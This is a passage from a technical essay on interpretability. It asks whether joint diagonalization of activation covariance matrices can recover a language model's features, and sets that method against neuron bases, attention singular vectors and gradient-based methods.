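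These figures are optimistic in practice because they assume typical directions and profiles and exact covariance matrices. Two features with proportional profiles remain inseparable, as in the square case. If 20,400 features have profiles of only ten numbers each, many pairs will be nearly proportional, and small estimation errors could then move the recovered directions far from the true ones.

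Computation is another obstacle. If there are at least as many conditions as features and the profiles are linearly independent, combinations of the covariance matrices span the same space as the n matrices aᵣaᵣᵀ, so finding the features means searching that space for rank-one matrices. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, study this search for matrices that need not be symmetric. The search is NP-hard in general, so they consider typical inputs. For d × d matrices, the answer is unique for subspaces of dimension up to (d − 1)², but they prove that a polynomial-time algorithm succeeds only up to about half that dimension. Their experiments suggest that the algorithm actually breaks down at about 71 percent. For cubic tensors, with as many conditions as dimensions, they report that the best known efficient methods approach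 2d terms. An efficient algorithm for 20,400 features from ten conditions would have to do far better than these methods.

At most d(d + 1)/2 matrices aᵣaᵣᵀ can be linearly independent, because each has only that many distinct entries. The method in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) requires this independence, so it can handle at most 8,390,656 sources in 4,096 dimensions. If a layer came close to the exponential capacity that Garg and colleagues derive, it would exceed this limit, and covariance matrices could not determine all its features.

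Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, find almost the same limit for ICA when one source may be Gaussian, so higher-order statistics do not always raise it. The mixing matrix is identifiable for every set of sources with at most one Gaussian exactly when linear combinations of the matrices aᵣaᵣᵀ include no other rank-one matrix. For typical directions aᵣ, this holds for up to d(d − 1)/2 sources. If no source is Gaussian, this limit does not apply, and the mixing matrix is identifiable as long as no two directions coincide.

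### Reading the coefficients

Even after finding all n writing directions, an analyst who wants to measure the features in an activation must solve x = As, which now has more unknowns than equations. Wang and Seigal point out that in this case one may recover the mixing matrix but can no longer invert it to recover the sources. A linear readout of feature 1 that is unaffected by the other features must be perpendicular to all of their writing directions. In the example with three features, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both (1, 1) and (0, 1), so no such readout exists.

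The best linear readout of feature r has weights proportional to C⁻¹aᵣ, where C is the covariance matrix of the condition. This readout explains a share λᵣaᵣᵀC⁻¹aᵣ of the feature's variance. Over all the features, these shares sum to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is d, the number of dimensions. In condition 1 of the example, the best readouts explain 8/9, 5/9 and 5/9 of the variance of the three features, which add up to 2. If 20,400 features share 4,096 dimensions, linear readouts can explain only 20 percent of a feature's variance on average.

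The features can still be detected. A rare feature can stand out when it is present even if its share of explained variance is low, because small errors on the many inputs where it is absent add up and lower that share. Detecting such a feature requires a nonlinear step, such as ignoring readings below a threshold or searching for the few features that best explain an activation.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out when such a step is necessary. They consider a classifier whose label probabilities depend on n hidden variables only through n′ independent linear combinations of them. An encoder maps each input to an m-dimensional activation, and a linear readout maps the activation to label probabilities. If m is at least n′, every encoder that minimizes the training loss is linear in the hidden variables, apart from components that the readout ignores. If m is smaller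 than n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear.

An experiment tested this with n′ = 8 and encoders of 2 to 10 dimensions. With fewer than 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder always fitted the label probabilities better than a linear one. With 8 or more, both fitted them almost perfectly.

Even a linear encoder mixes the hidden variables, and Zhou and Klindt describe two ways to separate them. The "complete" route applies when m, n and n′ are equal. If activations cannot be negative and training favours small ones, each neuron encodes exactly one variable under their assumptions about the data. The "sparse" route allows more variables than dimensions. If the sparsity and linear-independence conditions of Squires and Ravikumar's guarantee for dictionary learning hold, only one sufficiently sparse set of active variables can explain each activation. In simulations, ordinary linear decoding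 explained about n′/n of the variance, in line with the limit derived above, while supervised sparse decoding recovered the variables almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning was less accurate, with a mean correlation of about 0.86 between the recovered and true variables when one was active at a time, and a lower one when more were.

Ordinary joint diagonalization fits the complete route, where varied conditions could replace the constraints on the activations. In the sparse case, the tensor method could supply the writing directions and a sparse decoder could supply the coefficients. Neither version suits an encoder with fewer than n′ dimensions, because its activations are no longer a linear mixture. The theorems cover only the layer that feeds the final readout, in a network trained to the global optimum, so they do not establish which case applies to the middle layers of a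 language model. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap to be the uncertainty over whether real data come from a true sparse process.

Sparse autoencoders are designed for data in which only a few features are active at once, and theorists have begun to prove what they can recover. Chen and colleagues assume that each activation combines a few features, with non-negative coefficients, from a dictionary that may contain more than d features. Their training algorithm adjusts each unit's bias to control how often the unit is active. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature when the data follow their model, and describe this as the first such guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses whether the true dictionary is unique. If the data contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations, any rival dictionary that is efficient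 in both size and number of features used per input must use at least twice as many features as the true one on some inputs.

These guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares recovery rates on synthetic data with 128 known features. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of coefficients per input recovered 98.4 percent of the features when it kept 20 coefficients and 23.4 percent when it kept 50. The practical version of Chen and colleagues' algorithm recovered all the features when its settings covered the true range of feature frequencies, but only 3.9 percent when they did not. Joint diagonalization does not make these assumptions, but it requires the features to be uncorrelated.

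### Correlated features

The requirement of zero correlation is a problem even when there are few features. Put two features along the coordinate axes and give them the variances from the first example, 4 and 1 in condition 1 and 1 and 4 in condition 2. This time let their correlation be 0.5 in both conditions:

```
C₁ = | 4  1 |     C₂ = | 1  1 |
     | 1  1 |          | 1  4 |
```

The joint diagonalizer has reading directions of about (1, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1), and both transformed matrices are exactly diagonal. But the writing directions lie at about 12 and 78 degrees instead of 0 and 90. If the features were "is about Paris" and "is about France", adding the recovered Paris feature to an activation would also add some of the France feature.

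The fit shows no sign of the error. Its modulus of uniqueness is 0.40, which looks better than the 0.47 of the true variance profiles. The first readout correlates with the true feature 1 at 0.995 in condition 1 and 0.91 in condition 2, so it would probably pass an inspection of its strongest examples.

The size of the tilt depends on the correlation and on how strongly the variances change. If two features with correlation ρ swap variances v and w between the conditions, each direction tilts by an angle θ, where

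sin 2θ = 2ρ√(vw)/(v + w)

With variances of 4 and 1, a correlation of 0.1 causes a tilt of 2 degrees, and a correlation of 0.9 causes a tilt of 23 degrees. If the variances are 100 and 1 instead, a correlation of 0.5 causes a tilt of only 3 degrees. An analyst can therefore reduce the error by choosing conditions in which one feature hardly varies, such as texts about France that never mention Paris.

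A third condition may reveal the problem. If both features have variance 1 in that condition and their correlation is still 0.5, the two readouts have a correlation of 0.125. Sampling error could hide a discrepancy of that size in a small sample. If the variances are instead 2 and 3 and the covariance is 1, the wrong basis also fits the third condition exactly. Two uncorrelated features at 12 and 78 degrees would then produce the same three covariance matrices, so no test on these matrices can distinguish the two explanations.

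### Recovering groups of features

Joint block diagonalization relaxes the assumption that features are uncorrelated. It looks for a matrix B that makes every BCₖBᵀ block diagonal, with nonzero entries only inside square blocks along the diagonal. Features may be correlated only with others in the same block.

Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, develops this approach for covariance matrices. One motivating example is the heart, whose electrical axis rotates as it beats, so its signal occupies several dimensions. Lahat notes that splitting such a signal into single components may have no physical meaning. A common shortcut is to apply ordinary joint diagonalization and then cluster the components that still depend on each other. Lahat proves that this is less accurate than looking for the blocks directly.

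Block diagonalization gives a less specific result than a list of features, because any invertible mixture of the features within a block leaves the matrices block diagonal. For example, the data may determine the plane that contains the Paris and France directions without determining either direction. An analyst can still measure how much of an activation lies in that plane, or remove that part.

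*Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2017) states when the blocks themselves are unique. The theorem applies only if no block can be split further by another change of basis. The example with a correlation of 0.5 fails this test, because two conditions always allow an exact split into single components. Detecting that features belong in a group therefore requires at least three conditions, and the features' correlation must change in a way that no single pair of tilted directions can reproduce.

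Allowing small blocks reduces testability only slightly. With 4,096 dimensions, ordinary joint diagonalization predicts 8,386,560 zeros for each condition, and block diagonalization still predicts 8,384,512 if the features come in pairs. However, the features of language may not divide into small blocks. Paris is correlated with France, France with Europe, and Europe with politics, and a chain of such links would put all the features in one block. An analyst would then have to treat weak correlations as zero, and the groups would depend on the threshold the analyst chose.

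### Features with several dimensions or changing directions

Some features may need more than one direction even when their coordinates are uncorrelated. For example, a network could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two coordinates. If both coordinates vary more in diaries than in recipes by the same factor, their variance profiles are proportional, so joint diagonalization returns arbitrary axes for them. An analyst could then mistake these axes for two separate features.

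A harder case for the model is a feature whose direction depends on context, because the conditions then no longer share one matrix A. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give the most direct evidence on how covariance changes across activation space. They fitted mixtures of factor analyzers, which divide the space into regions and give each region its own centre and covariance matrix:

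Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

Here Wₖ has ten columns, which span the main directions of variation in region k, and Ψ is diagonal noise common to all regions. Each region has its own Wₖ, so the model does not assume a shared basis. They trained 12 mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model from Google. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and was trained on 100 million activations.

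Many of the regions had an identifiable theme, and the variation within them was also meaningful. One region of Llama's activation space centred on the word "National". Moving along its first three directions promoted words about historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. In a region about genres of fiction, the first three directions promoted words for fantasy, television and detective stories. Larger themes often covered several neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

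Shafran and colleagues also had people or a language model judge which parts of each decomposition were interpretable in context, and weighted the parts by size. The interpretable share averaged 96 percent for the mixtures and 29 percent for sparse autoencoders. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a mixture describes an activation with one centre and one offset, while an autoencoder uses many separate features. The mixture's offset was also judged as a whole, because rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves WₖWₖᵀ unchanged.

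Another of their experiments helps show what joint diagonalization would miss. They restricted the Gemma mixture to the region centres and tested it on a benchmark that measures whether a method can locate and change particular variables in a model. Accuracy hardly changed for a city's continent (86 percent), language (64 percent) or country (59 percent, against 60 with the full mixture). It fell from 80 to 39 percent for a variable that points to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The centres carried the geographical facts, while the answer's position depended on variation within regions. If an analyst used these regions as data conditions, subtracting each region's mean would remove the geographical information. Broader conditions, each covering many regions, would keep it because differences between the centres would count as variance.

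Local covariance matrices could differ even if all regions shared a single large dictionary of features, as long as each feature varied in only a few regions. The main directions of a region would then be those of the features that vary there. Two features that vary only in the same single region would be inseparable, as with the rotations of Wₖ, but features that vary in different combinations of regions could be separated. The 32,000 regions provide far more conditions than anyone is likely to label by hand.

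Shafran and colleagues did not test whether the regions share a dictionary. One test would be to fit the tensor model to the covariance matrices of some regions and check whether the same directions account for the rest. If each new region needed new directions, features would be local to their contexts, and there would be no shared basis for joint diagonalization to recover under any choice of conditions.

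## The objection that activation statistics do not show what the network uses

Even if every context shared one dictionary of uncorrelated features and joint diagonalization recovered it, the later layers might compute with other directions. Suppose we replaced all the layers after the one under study in a trained network with different layers, with any weights. For a fixed set of texts, the activations at the studied layer, their covariance matrices and the joint diagonalizer would all stay the same, even though the network would use the activations differently. No calculation from that layer's activations alone could detect the change.

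The basis could still be right despite this objection. Training adjusts the early and late layers together, so a trained network's activations may be organized in a way that suits their later use. But that is an empirical claim about training, and the uniqueness theorem does not support it.

### Features of the data and features of the network

Critics of activation-based methods distinguish features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which are the quantities the model computes with. In the earlier example, features 1 and 2 have writing directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a third condition can confirm that basis. Suppose the next layer reads only the first coordinate, which equals the sum of the two features. Raising either feature by one unit changes the layer's input by the same amount, and raising one while lowering the other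 equally leaves the input unchanged. The two features are real properties of the data, but the network uses only their sum. Changing one feature at a time would not reveal this, because each change would have an effect.

Text reflects far more regularities than a finite network can learn to use. Activations are functions of the text, so they can preserve regularities that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes them as if they were unrelated. An analyst studying the activations would find the curve and might think the network had learned it.

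Untrained networks are the extreme case. An invertible linear change of coordinates does not affect what joint diagonalization reads out. The method would therefore find the same features after a layer of random invertible weights as in the layer's input, with the same modulus of uniqueness and the same fit to a held-out condition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

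Activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose a layer uses ten neurons to approximate the square of a number, each responding to a different part of the number's range. The next layer uses only the weighted sum that approximates the square. The ten activations can still vary in ten linearly independent ways, so a covariance method could return ten features, all functions of the same number and most irrelevant to the next layer.

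The right level of description can be ambiguous too. If a network represents blue and red squares and circles by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, a sparse autoencoder will tend to learn four features, one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time. Joint diagonalization would return colour and shape, provided they are uncorrelated in every condition and their variance profiles differ. Later layers might use colour and shape separately or respond to particular combinations, and we can't tell which from the activations alone.

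A direction may not have one consistent effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single trained vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to the activations at four different strengths. Two vectors that each steered well for one task could also steer for an unrelated task when added together. In the mixing model, by contrast, a larger coefficient means more of the same feature, and a sum of writing directions means that both features are present. Hewitt's results show that later layers can treat a direction very differently from how the mixing model describes it, but the vectors came from a search for this behaviour, so they are not evidence that it is typical of directions found in natural activations.

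### Variance and influence across layers

Information about use has to come from somewhere else, such as the changes in an activation between layers. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a network's forward pass as a process in time, with layers as time steps and the attention contributions from other token positions as outside inputs. One step is nonlinear in the activation x. They therefore describe x by a list of functions Ψ(x), chosen so that a matrix T carries the list, at least approximately, from one layer to the next:

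Ψ(x′) = TΨ(x) + Hu

Here x′ is the activation one layer later, u is the outside input, and H describes that input's effect. T is a finite version of the Koopman operator, a standard tool for studying nonlinear dynamics. The eigenvectors of T, called Koopman modes, are patterns that each step only rescales.

The eigenvalues of T do not depend on the coordinates, because a change of basis acts on T by similarity. Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating them is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.5. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, the measured exponent was −0.506.

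Dhor and Chen also prove that the directions of high variance cannot coincide with the modes if T is non-normal, meaning it has no complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors, because principal components are always perpendicular. The condition number of the modes measures how far they are from perpendicular. It is 1 for perpendicular modes of unit length and grows as the modes get closer together. Dhor and Chen measured values of 10 to 100, which in two dimensions would correspond to modes only 11 degrees and 1 degree apart, respectively.

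The theorem rules out principal components as the modes, but it does not rule out joint diagonalizers, whose writing directions can be at any angle to one another. Joint diagonalizers could match the modes if each feature passed from layer to layer without mixing with the others. But covariance matrices from a single layer do not constrain T, so the two need not match.

Dhor and Chen then tested whether Koopman modes help explain behaviour. They used indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have mapped the circuit that does this in GPT-2 small. The modes predicted the effects of removing parts of the activation better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. The gap shrank by a factor of 4.1 as the distance between layers grew, which Dhor and Chen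 say the theorem predicts.

Given this result, defenders of joint diagonalization cannot assume that a theoretically well-determined object is a useful one. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object." Critics also have to explain why the purely statistical directions did better than directions derived from the network's own dynamics. This may be because, over short distances, the parts of an activation that vary most also tend to affect the output most.

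### Concepts in low-variance directions

High variance is a worse guide when the task is to find word-level concepts. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They built vectors for 27 concepts, such as verb endings and semantic relations, by averaging the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words. They compared these vectors with the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and converts the final activation into token scores. The leading eigenvectors of the rows' covariance matrix are the directions in which the rows vary most.

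The concept vectors lay mostly in low-variance directions. On average, the top eigenvectors had to cover 93 percent of the variance before they contained half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 76 percent for random vectors. By another measure, the concept vectors leaned towards low-variance directions in all 17 models, but random vectors did too. A fairer test is whether they leaned more strongly than matched random vectors, which they did in 13 models. Sparse-autoencoder features and linear probes also leaned towards low-variance directions, so subtracting paired activations is unlikely to be the only cause.

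Vectors built directly from the unembedding rows of the same kinds of word pairs instead aligned more with high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues suggest that syntax largely occupies these directions. When they steered models separately along the high-variance and low-variance parts of each concept vector, the high-variance part disrupted ordinary text more in four of five models. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 4.8 percent, against 1.8 percent for the low-variance part. However, they chose which steering strengths to count after running the experiment. Classifiers for parts of speech did better on the high-variance directions in six of eight models and worse in the other two, both from the Qwen 2.5 family.

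These findings count more against PCA than against joint diagonalization. An analyst who keeps only the top principal components may discard concepts, but joint diagonalization does not rank features by variance. Dividing a feature's variance by 1,000 in every condition leaves the cosines between its profile and the others unchanged, so the feature is as identifiable as before if the matrices are exact. In practice, small estimation errors could obscure such a feature. The evidence is also indirect, because Acharya and colleagues used the covariance of a weight matrix. They note that activation covariances may show additional structure.

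### Neurons as a basis that needs no recovery

A different response is to use the units the network already has. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are called neurons. A neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the running activation. The direction of that vector is the neuron's writing direction, and the analyst can read it from the weights without any statistics.

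There is also reason to expect neurons to matter, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the coordinates at that point would change what the network computes. Such coordinates are called a privileged basis. Joint diagonalization gives the same result whichever coordinates are used, so it does not take into account which ones the nonlinearity acts on.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons on subject-verb agreement, in which a model must choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". The researchers scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, so the task required no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder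 features.

Circuits built from the MLP's outputs, which sum the neurons' contributions, had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the output coordinates are not privileged. The activations in the mixing model usually come from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. No MLP nonlinearity privileges those coordinates either, so a method that finds a better basis there could add something that neurons do not provide.

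Individual neurons also had understandable effects. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, then selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. However, changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. A reasonably complete circuit also still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

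In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main role and another 7 percent have two related roles. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Cammarata argues that many responses that seem unrelated come from a neuron's role being gradually extended. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one role and how weak an activation to include.

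In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more detailed measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. They found that most neurons have a single role or one that dominates, but some have several.

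That sparsity looks less impressive in absolute numbers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a complete account of one prediction would be far too long for anyone to read.

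In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so the texts that activate it look unrelated even though its output is the same. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

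The difference between reading and writing also appears in applications. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

These results weaken the case for any recovered basis, but they do not show that neurons are the final units. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the premise that neurons may need further separation. Its method searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that have high kurtosis when projected onto the vocabulary, because neurons that encode one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis there. Like the neuron studies, it takes its directions from the weights, and it needs no activations.

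### Singular vectors of attention weights

Attention heads, which move information between token positions in a transformer, offer another way to find directions that the network uses. A head compares two activations r and s by computing rᵀΩs, where Ω is a matrix of learned weights. The singular value decomposition of Ω splits this score into a sum over pairs of directions, one applied to r and one to s. If the score depends on particular features, those directions might be the features.

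Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested whether a head's singular vectors align with the features it uses, in a small model whose features they could observe directly. They gave the model 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained a head to respond when one feature appeared in r and another in s. The head's top singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head's singular vectors aligned with all 20 pairs of features it needed.

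Alignment is provably exact after training if the head needs only one pair and the features are spread evenly in all directions. If the spread is uneven, alignment is approximate as long as the features overlap little. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so several features can align with them only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Training produced this arrangement in the small model, where the features the head needed moved away from all the others.

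That finding also gives some support to covariance methods. If a feature is uncorrelated with all other features and its writing direction a is perpendicular to theirs, multiplying any condition's covariance matrix by a removes every other feature's term and leaves a multiple of a. So a is an eigenvector of every condition's covariance matrix, even if the remaining features outnumber the remaining dimensions. Activation statistics can therefore reveal the features that later layers need if training makes their directions perpendicular to those of all other features and they are also uncorrelated with the rest.

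The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Franco and colleagues instead tested whether a few singular vectors account for a head's attention, as they should if the head uses few features and those features align with its singular vectors. In the heads they studied in Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four were typically enough by the end of training. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors. The largest contributions often came from directions with the smallest singular values, so ranking directions by singular value would have missed them. Some heads showed the pattern only weakly, and some singular vectors may reflect an overall tilt in the activations instead of individual features.

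### Combining activations with gradients

Gradients measure how a small change in an activation would alter a chosen output. Let g be the gradient for one input, and let G be the average of ggᵀ over a condition. Changing a feature's coefficient moves the activation along its writing direction, so the gradients for the coefficients are Aᵀg and their matrix is AᵀGA. In the same coordinates, the covariance matrix is BCBᵀ. Since B is the inverse of A, the product of the two is

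(BCBᵀ)(AᵀGA) = B(CG)A

If one basis makes both the covariance matrix C and the gradient matrix G diagonal, the product of the two diagonal matrices is a similarity transform of CG, so the basis's writing directions are eigenvectors of CG. Each eigenvalue is a feature's variance multiplied by the average squared effect of changing it, so features that don't affect the output have an eigenvalue of zero.

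In the case where the next layer reads only the first coordinate, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 0). Taking it to be (1, 0) gives

```
C₁G = | 5  0 |     C₂G = | 5  0 |
      | 1  0 |           | 4  0 |
```

Both matrices have one nonzero eigenvalue, 5. The corresponding writing direction is (5, 1) in condition 1 and (5, 4) in condition 2, but the reading direction is (1, 0) in both. The combined method therefore identifies the one quantity the network uses, which joint diagonalization splits in two. It also shows that the reading direction can stay constant while the writing direction changes with the correlations in the data.

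The Local Interaction Basis, a method published in 2024, applied a similar idea. It dropped activation directions that did not matter to the next layer and aligned the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one layer affect the next. It found features that interacted more sparsely than principal components in small networks trained for modular addition and image classification. It brought no substantial improvement on language models, so adding information about what the network uses was not enough by itself to produce an interpretable basis.

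Newer gradient methods do work on large language models, but their aim is narrower. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which surfaces concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It averages Jacobians over many token positions. Noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, so *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that groups activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and combines them with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The clusters resemble the data conditions of joint diagonalization, but here the analyst compares effects on later layers instead of variances.

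Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the lens captures less than a tenth of the activity inside its model Claude, and reports from experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the rest also has causal effects. A covariance matrix would mostly describe the activity that the lens leaves out. An informal study, *an exploration of the j lens*, ranks directions in Gemma-4-31B by their average effect on the output, a ranking that cannot be computed from variance.

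### Evidence that would change the assessment

The agreement benchmark that Arora and colleagues used could test this objection directly. An analyst could express the residual stream in the coordinates of a joint diagonalizer and count how many are needed to reproduce the model's choices. A count well below those for principal components, random bases and the original coordinates would show that activation statistics had identified something the network uses. If the basis fitted held-out covariance matrices but needed as many coordinates as PCA, the result would show that it describes the data better than it describes the computation.

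A second comparison would use A from an earlier layer, B′ from a later one and the average Jacobian J between them. The entries of B′JA measure how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one. A sparse matrix would suggest that the features are units of computation, provided the sparsity does not come from the residual stream. The residual stream copies most of its content forward, so even an untrained network could give a nearly diagonal matrix. The test should therefore replace J with J − I, which leaves only what the intervening layers add, and should include an untrained network as a control.

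It is not yet known whether short descriptions remain accurate across the hundreds of thousands of neurons that a large model needs for each token. If they do, researchers would have to show that a recovered basis explains the same behaviour with fewer units. If they fail for the weaker activations that inneratom-ai counted, the case for looking beyond neurons would be stronger. Interventions on named features, which a later section covers, would help to decide between these possibilities, but only if they change features in combination as well as one at a time.

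## How the basis is computed and how errors grow

Covariance matrices estimated from three or more conditions have no exact joint diagonalizer. Zhong and Girolami (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Approximate Joint Diagonalization of Square Matrices*, account for this by adding an error matrix to the model:

Cₖ = AΛₖAᵀ + Eₖ

The residual Eₖ contains everything the mixing model does not fit in condition k, including sampling error, rounding error and the effects of surplus or correlated features. Reducing the misfit in one condition usually increases it in another, and the cost function determines how the misfit is balanced across conditions.

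### Three cost functions

Afsari's paper analyses three cost functions. The simplest adds up the squares of the off-diagonal entries:

J₁(B) = Σₖ ‖BCₖBᵀ − diag(BCₖBᵀ)‖²

Here diag(M) keeps the diagonal of M and sets the other entries to zero, and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the two-feature example with no change of basis (B = I), the off-diagonal entries are 1 in condition 1 and 4 in condition 2. Each appears twice, so the objective is 34. Multiplying B by 0.1 multiplies every entry of BCₖBᵀ by 0.01 and reduces the objective from 34 to 0.0034, but the coordinates are exactly as correlated as before. Setting B to zero would make the objective zero.

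Algorithms that minimize J₁ must therefore restrict B. Mesloub, Abed-Meraim and Belouchrani (2013), in *A New Algorithm for Complex Non Orthogonal Joint Diagonalization*, review several ways to do this, such as normalizing the rows of B, adding a penalty of −log|det B|, or building B from simple matrices with determinant 1. Even with the determinant fixed, an algorithm with three or more features can lower the cost without separating any of them, by shrinking the rows of two badly separated features and lengthening the row of a well-separated one.

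Another cost function avoids this by measuring the misfit in the original coordinates:

J₂(B) = Σₖ ‖Cₖ − B⁻¹ diag(BCₖBᵀ) B⁻ᵀ‖²

J₂ deletes the off-diagonal entries, transforms the result back and compares it with Cₖ. Rescaling a row of B doesn't change J₂, because B⁻¹ cancels the rescaling. In the example, J₂ is 34 for both B = I and B = 0.1 I. The drawback of J₂ is that the activation coordinates with the largest variances dominate the sum.

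Pham's log-determinant criterion depends on neither scale:

J₃(B) = Σₖ [log det diag(BCₖBᵀ) − log det(BCₖBᵀ)]

The determinant of a positive definite matrix is never larger than the product of its diagonal entries, and the two are equal only if the matrix is diagonal. Each term is therefore zero if its matrix is diagonal and positive otherwise. With two features, the term for each condition is −log(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the features in that condition. With B = I, r² is 0.2 in condition 1 and 0.8 in condition 2, so J₃ is 0.22 + 1.61 = 1.83.

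Pham derived this criterion from maximum likelihood, which weights each condition by its sample size. Some later work, including *Joint Approximate Diagonalization under Orthogonality Constraints* (de Vlaming and Slob, 2021), omits the weights. Without them, a condition with 5,000 tokens counts as much as one with 5 million, so an analyst with very unequal samples should restore them.

### Whitening and pairwise rotations

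The classic procedure whitens the data and then searches for a rotation. In the example, whitening by the average covariance matrix gives

```
WC₁Wᵀ = |  0.73  −0.54 |     WC₂Wᵀ = | 1.27  0.54 |
        | −0.54   1.27 |             | 0.54  0.73 |
```

The algorithm now picks two coordinates, i and j, and rotates them by an angle θ. The rotation changes only rows and columns i and j of each matrix. It doesn't change the total of the squared off-diagonal entries outside position (i, j), because it only redistributes them between the two rows. The best θ therefore makes the (i, j) entries as small as possible across all conditions.

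That angle can be found geometrically. If cᵢⱼ are the entries of a condition's whitened matrix, the condition can be plotted as the point (cᵢᵢ − cⱼⱼ, 2cᵢⱼ). Rotating the coordinates by θ turns every point by 2θ around the origin. A point on the horizontal axis has a zero off-diagonal entry, so the algorithm finds the line through the origin that best fits the points and turns it onto that axis. In the example, the points (−0.54, −1.07) and (0.54, 1.07) lie on a line at 63.4 degrees, so θ is half that, 31.7 degrees. The rotation makes both matrices diagonal, and multiplying it by W gives rows proportional to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which are the true reading directions up to sign, scale and order.

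With more features, the algorithm repeats this step for every pair of coordinates, which makes one sweep. A later rotation can partly undo an earlier one, so the sweeps continue until one changes almost nothing. Each rotation lowers J₁ or leaves it unchanged, but this does not guarantee the best possible basis. Kuleshov, Chaganty and Liang, in *Simultaneous diagonalization*, note that nobody has proved global convergence, even for widely used methods. In their 1,000 runs on random sets of 15 × 15 matrices, the final objective values at each noise level fell within a narrow range, which suggests that poor local solutions are rare. They also prove that if the noise is small enough, starting from the eigenvectors of a single matrix leads to a solution covered by the standard error bounds.

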